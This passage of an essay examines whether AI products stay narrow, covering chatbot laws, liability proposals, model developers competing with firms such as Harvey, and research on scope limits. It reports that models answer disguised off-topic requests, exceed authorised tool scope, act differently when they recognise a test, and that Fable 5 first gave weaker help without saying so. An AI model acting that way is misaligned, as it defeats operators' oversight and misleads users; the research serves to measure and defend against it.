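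The bill would make it harder to offer broad products to the public, because a general assistant would have to recognise and refuse questions that belong to more than a dozen professions. A chatbot that handles refunds would seldom receive such questions. But a chatbot that only gave the public legal advice would be just as exposed to liability as ChatGPT. The bill also excludes developers that license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would be liable for what ChatGPT tells a tenant about an eviction, but not for what a housing charity's chatbot says using the same model. A developer could therefore reduce its risk by selling its general-purpose model through other companies' products, as the layered view of the market predicts.

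S7263 had reached the Senate's floor calendar by 26 February 2026. An August copy of *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) doesn't list it among the bills that had passed at least one chamber, so it had probably not passed either chamber by then. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union's two tracks

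The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model itself, so the developer can't avoid them by selling it only inside narrow products.

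The Act's duties depend mostly on a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system is generally "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Its provider must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and, before selling the system, show that it meets the Act's requirements. A system that handles refunds is usually outside the list, and its provider has to do little more than ensure customers are told they are talking to an AI.

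The Act also favours narrow systems within the list. A system that performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as spotting duplicate job applications, can avoid being classed as high-risk unless it profiles people. A supplier of recruitment software may therefore gain by selling a tool that spots duplicates instead of one that ranks candidates. The supplier itself assesses whether its system qualifies for this exemption and must document the assessment.

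A customer who changes an AI product's purpose can take on the provider's responsibilities. Suppose an airline buys a general assistant for writing letters, then sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the airline becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes over the original provider's duties for that version. The original provider must still help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A seller can therefore save itself a good deal of work by adding one sentence to its terms, without making the assistant any less able to rank applicants.

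### Intended use in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated products by intended use for decades. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the product's label, its advertising, its design and how the company sells it.

Narrow medical claims are cheaper to prove. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the disease, and images from one model of camera. The supporting study had 900 patients. At 900 patients per disease, a product that claimed to diagnose 500 diseases would need 450,000. A maker that wants to add a major new use normally has to return to the FDA, which adds to the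 cost of extending the product.

But a rule based on intended use can also favour general products in sensitive fields, because it can burden a specialist firm that is open about what its product does and spare a generalist that disclaims the same use. A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing pneumonia has to satisfy the FDA, but it may not have to if it offers a general assistant that answers the same question and makes no medical claims for it. The European Act has a similar effect on hiring software, because a product made for ranking applicants is high-risk from the start, while a general assistant becomes high-risk only when somebody gives it that purpose.

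### Real narrowing or a narrow label

A company can respond to these laws by restricting its product or by describing it differently. Which response works depends on each law's criteria.

| Rule | What earns lighter treatment | Is a new description enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Use only for customer service | Perhaps, if nobody checks how people use it |
| S9051B, customer service | The purpose, and inability to leave it | No |
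| S9051B, internal use | Use only inside a business | No, but the product can be as broad as the business likes |
| SB 243, video games | Inability to discuss certain topics | No |
| S7263 (proposed) | Not giving advice that requires a licence | No |
| EU AI Act, systems | A declared purpose outside the high-risk list | Often |
| US device law | No medical intention | Sometimes, since design and sales also count |

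Lawyers already treat exemptions as something companies can aim to qualify for. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* advises companies to compare their AI companions with the uses that each state exempts. That is sensible advice, but a company following it may find it cheaper to change how its website describes the product than to change the product itself.

Even a law that tests the product itself needs enforcement. Suppose narrowing the product costs a retailer $200,000 a year in engineering and lost sales, while changing only the wording costs $5,000. A retailer that changes only the wording pays $1 million for 40 violations if the attorney general catches it. With a 10% chance of being caught, changing the wording costs $105,000 on average, which is still less than narrowing the product. Narrowing becomes cheaper only when the chance of being caught is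 above 19.5%.

New York's condition should be fairly easy to enforce because anybody can test it. A parent or a journalist can ask a help-desk chatbot for a poem, save the answer and send it to the complaints website that the attorney general must maintain. Proving that a company secretly intended its assistant for medical use takes much more work.

### Aguirre's case against relying on the market

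Some people want legislators to go much further because they doubt the market will keep the most capable AI narrow. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the largest profits in AI will come from replacing workers rather than assisting them. To replace a worker, a system has to handle varied tasks without constant supervision, so companies have a strong reason to combine abilities that would be safer in separate systems.

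Aguirre takes "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence, and says the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable, but it works in one field and takes no actions. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" of this kind, powerful but under human control. Branwen had argued that agents would beat tools in the market. Aguirre accepts much of that argument and sees it as a reason to change the market's rules.

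Aguirre proposes much heavier liability for systems that combine all three properties. It would be strict, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies. Executives could be personally liable. A safe harbour would protect systems that clearly lack one of the properties from these harsher rules. Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI.

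Liability rules can strongly affect which product a company builds. Suppose a general agent would earn a company $600 million a year more than a set of narrow tools but cause $1 billion in harm. If victims must prove carelessness and can do so in a fifth of cases, the company pays $200 million and builds the agent. Under strict liability, it pays the full $1 billion and does better with the tools. It could still build the agent under strict liability if testing and safeguards brought the harm below $600 million.

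Liability deters a company less when the damage it could cause exceeds its assets. If a firm with $50 billion in assets causes $500 billion in damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Joint liability and compulsory insurance would help, but insurers already hesitate to cover AI, and compensation is impossible after a catastrophe that nobody survives. These limits are the main reason to think Aguirre's plan also needs the computing caps.

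### Objections and replies

A country that adopts strict rules alone may lose business to companies elsewhere. Liability can partly prevent this because it can apply to anyone who sells in the country. S9051B similarly covers chatbots used in New York wherever the company is based. But a large country can impose its rules on foreign companies more easily than a small one, and liability at home wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory or army from building a general agent for its own use. Aguirre argues that no country would win a race to build AI that nobody can control, so rival governments have reason to agree on limits and verify them through the specialised chips that AI requires. Such an agreement would require governments to share his view of the danger and be able to detect cheating.

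Heavy legal duties could also reduce competition at home. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1119 records a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Strict liability for general agents could do the same, leaving only a few companies that can afford to pay claims. Supporters can reply that start-ups mostly build narrow products, which the safe harbour would protect. But it would protect them only if a small firm could show cheaply that its product qualifies.

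The definition is a harder problem. A law would have to fix the point at which the heavier liability begins, but autonomy, generality and intelligence are matters of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had to rely on their own judgment to grade systems for autonomy and generality. Coding agents would be hard to place because they have a narrow set of users but a wide range of actions. A company could also sell twenty narrow services and a coordinator that combines them, and claim the safe harbour for each part.

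Legislators could deal with the last problem by judging the whole system a customer uses. They could also require the company to prove that it qualifies for the safe harbour, so that doubtful cases count as general. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, without an exact definition of danger. But a company has to decide what to build years before a court rules, and if it can't tell whether a product will qualify, it may abandon harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

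The last objection is that people would lose the benefits of general agents. The peanut allergy case is a small example of a safety rule removing something useful, and a delay in medical research could lead to many deaths. Aguirre replies that tools under human control can provide most of what people want from AI, including scientific advances. This is plausible for work that divides into separate problems, such as predicting the shape of a protein, but less convincing for work in which each step depends on the others. Drexler's critics doubted that such work could be divided among narrow services without delay. Under a liability rule, though, a company that expected a general agent to find cures sooner could still build one if it was willing to pay for the harm the agent caused.

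## Whether specialist firms or model developers keep the customer

A safe harbour would protect the makers of narrow products from heavy liability, but their suppliers could still compete with them. The legal AI firm Harvey buys models from Anthropic, which began selling its own tools for lawyers in 2026. If model developers win such customers, the independent specialists in the layered view of the market may disappear, even if developers keep selling narrow products under their own names.

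### How a bundle takes customers from a specialist

A company that dominates one market can take over a neighbouring one without offering a better product. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) gives the example of RealNetworks, which had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software in 1998. Microsoft made a player with no major improvements over Real's and included it in Windows at no extra charge. Most of Real's users already ran Windows, and Real quickly lost market share.

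The strategy has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a market whose customers mostly use its own product already.
2. It builds its own version of the target's product, reusing components where it can.
3. It sells the two products only as a bundle.
4. The target loses the customers who want the attacker's original product, and its costs per customer rise.

The third step, bundling, hurts the specialist most. Suppose 1,000 firms would each pay between $0 and $100 per employee for a general assistant and, independently, between $0 and $100 for a legal tool, with both amounts spread evenly. At $50, a specialist sells its legal tool to 500 firms. If a developer launches an equally good tool for $50, the specialist can keep its customers by charging slightly less. But if the developer sells the assistant and the legal tool only together, for $100, a customer that values the assistant at $90 will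 choose the bundle unless the specialist charges less than $10. If the specialist stays at $50, it keeps only 250 of its 500 customers, those that value the assistant at less than $50.

The specialist does better if customers have a reason to prefer its tool. It keeps 350 of the 500 firms if its tool is worth $20 more to each firm than the developer's version, or if the tools are equally good but switching would cost each firm $20. If either amount is $50, the specialist keeps all 500.

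Few targets have collapsed the way Real did. Of the 42 attacks that Eisenmann and colleagues list, the attacker largely or fully displaced the target in four, entered the market without dislodging the target in 30, and failed or was doing poorly in eight. They chose the cases to develop the theory, not as a representative sample, and judged them in 2010, when some of the contests would continue for years.

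AI developers have some of the advantages Microsoft had, since many of a specialist's customers already use a general assistant and the developer can use the same model for both products. But developers can't rely on strong network effects. Eisenmann and colleagues also point out that an attack may be unprofitable if the target can enter the attacker's market with a similar bundle. Harvey doesn't have to train a general-purpose model to do that, because it can rent one from the attacker's rivals.

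### Assets that protect a specialist

The specialist's extra $20 can come from what the economist David Teece calls complementary assets, the things a company needs besides an invention to profit from it. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) distinguishes generic assets, which are widely available, from co-specialised ones, which depend on the invention as much as it depends on them. When an invention is easy to copy, whoever controls the co-specialised assets has an advantage over the inventor. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this may apply to AI, because he expects enough companies to supply foundation models that owning one will not by itself give a company market power.

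Some of these assets protect specialists less than they seem to. A law firm's documents belong to the law firm, which can connect them to any product it trusts. Market data belongs to companies such as FactSet, which can work with a developer as easily as with a start-up. In February 2026, Anthropic released a plug-in it had created with FactSet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026).

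Fitting the product to a customer's workflow is probably better protection. If a specialist has built a law firm's review steps into its product and the lawyers have learned to use it, replacing the product takes months of work. However, better general models could reduce that work too. Certification is more likely to delay a model developer than to stop it, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a clinical study.

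Trust also affects who keeps the customer. A specialist that has passed a company's security and legal checks has an advantage, but so does a developer whose assistant the company already uses. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* says customers can buy the product through Amazon's cloud marketplace, which lets them use existing vendor relationships and shortens procurement. A bank that already buys from Amazon may therefore find Anthropic's product easier to approve than a start-up's.

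### Anthropic's thirteen tools

In June 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic's industry tools threatened companies that build on its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) summarises the report, which counts 13 tools. The first was Claude Code in February 2025, and the latest were Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services, all from May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude for Small Business with new automation workflows* (2026) counts only five versions for particular markets. Part of the difference comes from what counts as industry-specific, since programmers in every industry use Claude Code.

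Anthropic's announcements confirm that the products exist but describe them as less distinct than 13 separate pieces of software. The company calls Claude for Small Business a package of connectors and ready-to-run workflows. The package runs on Claude Cowork, a general agent that carries out tasks across several applications. AI Central's *Claude Moves In* describes Claude for Legal similarly and adds that both products need a person's approval before they send, post or pay anything. VentureBeat's *Financial firms get a purpose-built Claude* calls the first finance product essentially a special version of Claude for Enterprise. In May, Anthropic added ten finance agents for jobs such as drafting pitch decks and reviewing financial statements.

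Anthropic can therefore enter an industry by adding connections and instructions to its existing products, which fits the second step of envelopment unusually well. This also suggests that a new tool need not be a large investment in one industry, so a launch alone is weak evidence that Anthropic will stay in that market.

The most worrying claim for specialists is that Anthropic no longer always tells customers before launching products that might compete with theirs. PYMNTS attributes this claim to The Information, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to PYMNTS. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, DeFelice, of the firm Harbor, says that several legal AI companies run on Claude and that the overlap with Anthropic's plug-ins is now obvious. Bloomberg Law also sells legal technology, so it competes in this market.

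Application firms told The Information that their products fit their industries better, meet industry requirements such as letting customers inspect what the system did, and offer a choice of models. The choice of models may be the hardest for a model developer to match. Anthropic can hire lawyers and add audit records, but it has little reason to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers.

### When a supplier gains by competing with its customers

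Anthropic earns money from specialists that use Claude, so it loses some revenue whenever it takes one of their customers. Suppose a specialist charges $100 for a contract review. It pays the developer $30 for the model, which costs the developer $10 to run, and spends another $50 on sales, support and legal staff. The specialist and the developer each earn $20. If the developer sells its own review with the same $50 in other costs, its profit is the price minus $60.

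| Price of the developer's review | Developer's profit | Change from supplying the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | $20 more |
| $80 | $20 | None |
| $70 | $10 | $10 less |

The developer gains if it can win the customer at the old price. But an equally efficient specialist can cut its price to $80 without losing money, and at that price the developer earns as much by supplying the model as by serving the customer itself.

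Eisenmann and colleagues discuss a broader version of this argument, in which Chicago School economists held that a monopolist can't increase its profit by bundling in a complementary product. The economist Michael Whinston showed that this is true only if the monopolist's product is essential to every use of the complement, and the complement's market is perfectly competitive and has no economies of scale.

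The legal market does not meet the first condition, because a specialist can use another developer's model. If the specialist in the example switches, the first developer loses the $20 that gave it a reason not to compete. It then gains from selling its own review at any price above $60. Buying from several developers increases a specialist's bargaining power, but it also leaves each developer with less reason to stay out of the specialist's market.

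### What Anthropic stops customers from building

PYMNTS also relays a report that Anthropic would make a new Mythos model perform worse for customers developing their own AI software or hardware. The actual restriction was much narrower than that description, which taken literally would cover nearly every specialist firm. Anthropic had already changed the restriction by the time PYMNTS published.

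The model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 and additional safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original terms, which applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems to train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give weaker help with these requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

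Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within a day or so but kept the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, sets out the new terms. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to an older Opus model and notify the user. Firms that connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model answer instead.

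The restriction was still in place that autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes "a narrow set" of tasks, such as writing low-level programs for certain non-standard chips. For developers, *Refusals and fallback* describes the blocked category as help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. It warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even if the model produces no answer.

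Anthropic's main stated reason is safety. It worries about speeding up other developers whose models may pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also told Fortune that it wanted to preserve an American lead in chips and software, and that bans on building competing AI are standard in the industry. Critics suspected a commercial motive. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the hidden version lent support to the argument that AI companies use safety to justify "monopolistic behavior". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may have both motives and thinks it is legitimate either way for the company to want to keep rivals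 from using the model.

A firm that builds a contract-review product on Claude should rarely run into this restriction. It matters more to a specialist that wants to train its own leading model so that it can stop depending on developers, because the firm can't use Anthropic's best public model for much of that work. Fine-tuning a small legal model is less clear. It isn't among Anthropic's examples, but the result might replace Claude for some tasks, so a cautious firm would check its contract first.

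### Harvey's growth and its own model

Harvey grew quickly in the months after Anthropic entered the legal market. Its annual recurring revenue was $350 million in August (Dina, 2026, *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*) and had passed $400 million by September, according to co-founder Winston Weinberg (cited in Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). Between March and September, its customer count rose from 1,300 to more than 3,000 and its revenue roughly doubled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). The growth therefore came mainly from adding customers, not from selling more to each one. Customers now pay an average of about $130,000 a year.

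One of those customers is Microsoft's in-house legal team, which pays for a specialist product even though Microsoft sells its own general assistant.

The figures don't show that Harvey is safe. Recurring revenue projects current subscriptions over a year and doesn't subtract what Harvey pays for models. Claude for Legal had also been on sale for only four months, so law firms that preferred it might still have been under contract with Harvey.

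Harvey is reducing its dependence on the largest developers. It has released Tenet, a legal model fine-tuned from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other firms can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so Moonshot can't raise the price of each answer as Anthropic or OpenAI could. Harvey still relies on Moonshot or another developer for a better base model when Kimi K3 falls behind. Harvey also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. In the contract-review example, cutting the model's cost from $30 to $12 would let the specialist charge as little as $62 without losing money.

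Harvey also seems to be widening what it sells. In September it bought Guardrails AI, which makes security software for AI agents. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, in *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession), see the company growing from an assistant for lawyers into a platform on which others depend. In an earlier essay, they argued that law connects a business's other functions and so offers a way into professional services generally. If Harvey follows that path, it will compete with general assistants in more of the work they already do, and its knowledge of law will protect it less.

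Model developers have already taken much of the market for coding tools, and the same could happen to Harvey in law. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI received about three quarters of spending on coding tools in 2025 but less than a third in 2026. Those other companies' combined revenue still rose from about $3 billion to $10 billion. A specialist can therefore grow fast while model developers take most of its market, so Harvey's revenue alone isn't enough to tell whether this is happening in law.

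### How investors reacted

Share prices moved sharply when Anthropic launched its tools, but not always in the same direction. Its release of a legal plug-in early in 2026 triggered a sell-off that wiped $830 billion from software and services stocks over six trading days, according to BusinessWorld's *Anthropic touts new AI tools weeks after legal plug-in spurred market rout*. Some of the companies affected were Anthropic's partners. When Anthropic announced more tools on 24 February, several partners' shares rose: Salesforce by 4%, FactSet by 5% and DocuSign by nearly 6%.

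Despite their earlier gain, FactSet's shares fell by as much as 8.1% on 5 May after Anthropic introduced the ten finance agents, and Morningstar's fell by more than 3%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Investors seem to have treated FactSet in February as a useful partner and in May as a company the agents might harm. Both views are reasonable. AI agents need financial data, so they may increase demand for FactSet's, but a bank whose agents collect that data may need fewer subscriptions to FactSet's software.

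These reactions are evidence of investors' fears or hopes, not of customers' behavior. Meanwhile, private investors raised Harvey's valuation from $11 billion in March to about $15.5 billion in September, roughly 39 times its annual recurring revenue. At that price, they are betting on years of further growth despite competition from Anthropic and other rivals.

### A narrow product from a general company

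Which firm keeps the customer does not by itself show whether AI products are becoming narrower or more general. If Anthropic took all of Harvey's customers, law firms might have replaced a start-up's legal tool with an equally narrow one from a model developer. Harvey, a specialist firm, could also beat Anthropic by turning its product into a broad assistant for every profession.

Anthropic's industry packages are hard to classify as narrow or general because they add legal or financial functions to a general agent without necessarily removing its other abilities. A shopkeeper who installs Claude for Small Business to chase unpaid invoices may also use Cowork to plan a holiday. Whether the product is narrow in practice depends on what buyers allow it to do and use it for.

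If law firms cancelled their legal tools and used a standard assistant instead, without buying a legal package from anyone, that would be better evidence that products were becoming general. The evidence would be stronger still if they also dropped their separate accounting and recruitment products. Developers might then stop selling industry packages because customers no longer saw a need for them.

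Evidence for narrowness would include law firms paying extra for a developer's legal product while blocking its use for anything else, or developers selling legal agents without the general assistant. Usage records would also help distinguish demand for a narrow product from demand for a general one. If lawyers with Claude for Legal use it almost entirely for contracts and court papers, Anthropic has sold them a narrow product in practice, but if half their use is for budgets, travel and marketing, the legal package may mainly have been a way to sell them the general assistant.

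## Whether limits on scope hold

A law firm may not want its lawyers planning holidays with the legal assistant it pays for, and an airline gains nothing from a help desk that does customers' homework. Either company can restrict the product, for example by instructing the model to refuse other subjects. This takes little effort, but many restrictions fail when users try to get around them. The company could also look for a model that lacks the unwanted abilities, so that even persistent users couldn't access them. Removing abilities from a model is harder, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to do it.

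### Instructions against off-topic requests

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models keep to one job when a system prompt tells them to. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources assistant. Each prompt listed what the agent should do and what it must refuse, and gave it a standard reply to off-topic requests. They ran 20 open-weight models in these roles and sent them three kinds of request: requests that belonged to the agent's job, off-topic factual exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, and requests for the same off-topic answers disguised as part of the job.

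Lei and colleagues report in their introduction that the average model fails to refuse 12% of plain off-topic requests and 71% of disguised ones. In their detailed English results, the averages for the 12 models they compare by family are higher, at about 30% and 74%.

Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal in one score. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32% of proper requests. It refused 80.42% of plain off-topic requests and 35.82% of disguised ones, so its average refusal rate was

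(80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12%.

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance and refusal rates, which falls closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does:

(2 × 99.32 × 58.12) / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.3.

An ordinary average would be 78.7. The choice of average matters most for extreme products. A help desk that answered everything would score 100 for accepting proper requests and 0 for refusing improper ones, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 0.

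The score also weights plain and disguised requests equally, although probably few airline passengers disguise their requests. If one in 20 were disguised, GPT-OSS 120B would refuse about 78% of all off-topic requests.

The leading closed models of 2025 did much better, but cheaper ones from the same companies did not.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
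|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini refused a third of the proper requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain off-topic ones. If a company saves money by routing each request to a cheap model first, that model may be the worst at recognising what to refuse. Lei and colleagues also got two leading models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to answer a coding question outside their assigned roles, using a further method whose details they withheld.

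A model that has gone off topic once is more likely to do so again. Lei and colleagues took off-topic requests that the human-resources assistant had failed to refuse and followed each with another off-topic request. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B then refused 53% of plain requests, down from nearly all, and 3% of disguised ones, down from 69%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of the plain requests. Starting a new conversation for each task would limit the problem, but customers would have to repeat themselves.

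Lei and colleagues greatly improved some models' scores by adding a sentence after each user message. They told the model either to go back to its system prompt before answering or to restate the request in its simplest form first. The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95, mainly because the model refused 85% of disguised requests instead of 4%. GPT-5 gained about 3 points from either sentence. But the reminder lowered the score of Google's Gemma-3 27B from 64 to 51, because the model began to refuse most proper requests. An airline would therefore have to test the sentence on its own model with its own customers' questions.

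### Requests near the edge of the job

An algebra question is clearly outside the scope of an airline's chatbot. Requests closer to a chatbot's job are harder to classify. For example, a clinic may want its chatbot to give opening hours but not diagnoses, and a carmaker may forbid any mention of competitors.

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested rules like these with 5,920 requests to chatbots for eight invented organisations. All seven models in the main results handled at least 97% of ordinary permitted requests correctly, but they refused only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden requests and 3% to 20% of disguised ones. GPT-5 refused the smallest share of both kinds, although it had refused 98% of the plain off-topic requests from Lei and colleagues.

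Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring. Choi and colleagues counted a response to a forbidden request as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refused. If a patient described chest pain and the chatbot gave the emergency number without attempting a diagnosis, the response might be marked wrong even though it followed the clinic's rule. The requests may explain the rest, since a question about symptoms is closer to the purpose of a clinic's chatbot than an exam question is to that of a bank's.

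Newer models follow a single rule well but have trouble when several apply at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 882 rules for 30 invented companies and 900 requests that each involved at least two of the rules. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a company's chatbot which of its lunches to choose, when the chatbot is allowed to describe the company's products but not to give personal medical advice. The chatbot should answer only part of the question.

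When Liu and colleagues split these requests so that each tested only one rule, five models made errors on 2% to 4% of them. On the combined requests, error rates rose to between 16% (GPT-5.5, the lowest of the nine models tested on them) and 49% (DeepSeek-V3.2). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors on 27%. Seven of the nine had the most trouble with requests where a condition had to be met first, such as checking who the customer was before releasing information. In some of the errors, the chatbot withheld something it should have provided, which is the opposite of a scope failure.

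These rates depend heavily on the choice of requests. Liu and colleagues looked for combinations of rules that were likely to cause errors. When a model instead wrote requests straight from the companies' rules, the error rate for two of the models tested was 4%, compared with 32% under the full method. The automatic judge, however, lowered the measured rates. In a check against human reviewers, it missed about 30% of the errors they found and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct answers. If it did the same throughout, the true average error rate across the nine models was about 44%, rather than the measured 33%.

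Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots and found that 48% involved more than one rule. Those exchanges were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. The researchers also sent 30 difficult requests to each of the public chatbots run by Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong.

Tests may also make chatbots look more obedient than they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognises that its rules are being tested may follow them more carefully than it would with a customer.

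Some companies' chatbots have already publicly answered questions outside their intended subjects. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that the restaurant chain's service agent answered coding questions after a little prompting. Chipotle fixed the problem and faced little more than jokes. McLaughlin and Holmes's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* describes a more embarrassing case, in which someone got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up that supplied the software, apologised to Gap. A chatbot that one determined customer can steer to another subject would also be hard to classify as "unable to respond" under New York's law.

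### Filters

A filter can block an off-topic request even if the model would have answered it, but filters also make mistakes.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes an off-topic filter for a JPMorgan Chase chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. The researchers trained a small model on 250 harmless queries from real users and 250 invented off-topic ones. They tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of which human reviewers had marked as off-topic.

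| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained as a filter | 76% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2, given instructions | 72% | 0.45 |
| The same small model, untrained | 77% | 0.44 |

Accuracy alone is misleading because a filter that let every query through would classify 154 of the 200 correctly, or 77%. Macro F1 gives equal weight to proper and off-topic queries, and the same filter would score 0.44 on it. The untrained model also scored 77% and 0.44, so it probably blocked almost nothing.

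The trained filter was better at finding off-topic queries, but it also blocked proper ones. Its results imply that it caught about half of the off-topic queries and blocked about one in six of the proper ones. At that rate, a help desk with 40,000 proper queries a day would turn away more than 6,000 of them. The bank could make the filter more lenient, but then it would catch fewer off-topic queries. Lakara and colleagues had another model write the instructions for GPT-5.2, which might have done better with more careful ones.

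Filters seem better suited to recognising attacks than off-topic questions. For a second JPMorgan product, a search engine for financial reports, Lakara and colleagues trained a filter to detect attempts to override the product's instructions. It was 95% accurate, compared with 78% for GPT-5.2. Such attempts may have more in common with one another than off-topic questions do, since those can be about anything.

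A filter and instructions together should catch more off-topic requests than either alone. If the model wrongly answers 10% of off-topic requests and the filter misses half, 5% get past both, provided that their failures are independent. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, in which case the second check adds much less.

### Limits on tools

A limit on tools doesn't depend on whether the model follows its instructions. A help desk without a payment tool can't pay anyone, even if a customer persuades the model to agree to a payment.

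A refusal in conversation is a poor substitute for such a limit. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a test with 2,304 prompts in which models declined unsafe requests in chat but carried them out when they had a tool. In the worst cases, a model carried out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A company that tests only its assistant's chat responses could therefore badly misjudge what the assistant will do with tools.

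Many products can't do their jobs without a powerful tool, so the limit has to be built into the tool. For example, an airline's refund program can cap each payment at the fare and send it only to the card the passenger used. A passenger who talked the model into an undeserved refund would then get back at most their own fare, though the airline would still lose that money. Limits on tools also don't restrict what the model discusses, so the help desk could still talk about Nazi Germany.

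Tool limits are hardest to set for general tools, such as a coding agent's ability to run commands. A company can block the agent's account from the payroll files, for example, but it can't list in advance every command a programmer might need. It often gives the model written instructions on which systems the agent may touch and relies on the model to comply.

*ScopeBench* (2026) describes 30 security-testing scenarios in which the agent's goal lay outside the area the client had authorised, so an agent that obeyed the limit had to fail. Models with nearly equal skill differed considerably in how well they kept to the limit, so a buyer can't judge a model's obedience from its ability. The researchers also found 331 violations in runs where the agent never submitted the forbidden result. A client who checked only the final result would have missed all of them.

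Written limits help more if a second model checks each command against them. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), researchers gave the checking models a statement of what the user had authorised. Every checker then let through fewer out-of-scope commands. In tests of complete tasks, agents that had such statements proposed no out-of-scope commands. But the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, so nothing was missing or wrong. Nobody was trying to fool the checker either. A company would have to write its own limits and keep them up to date.

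### Training a model on one subject

All these measures leave the model's other abilities in place. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether developers could create strong models with only narrow abilities.

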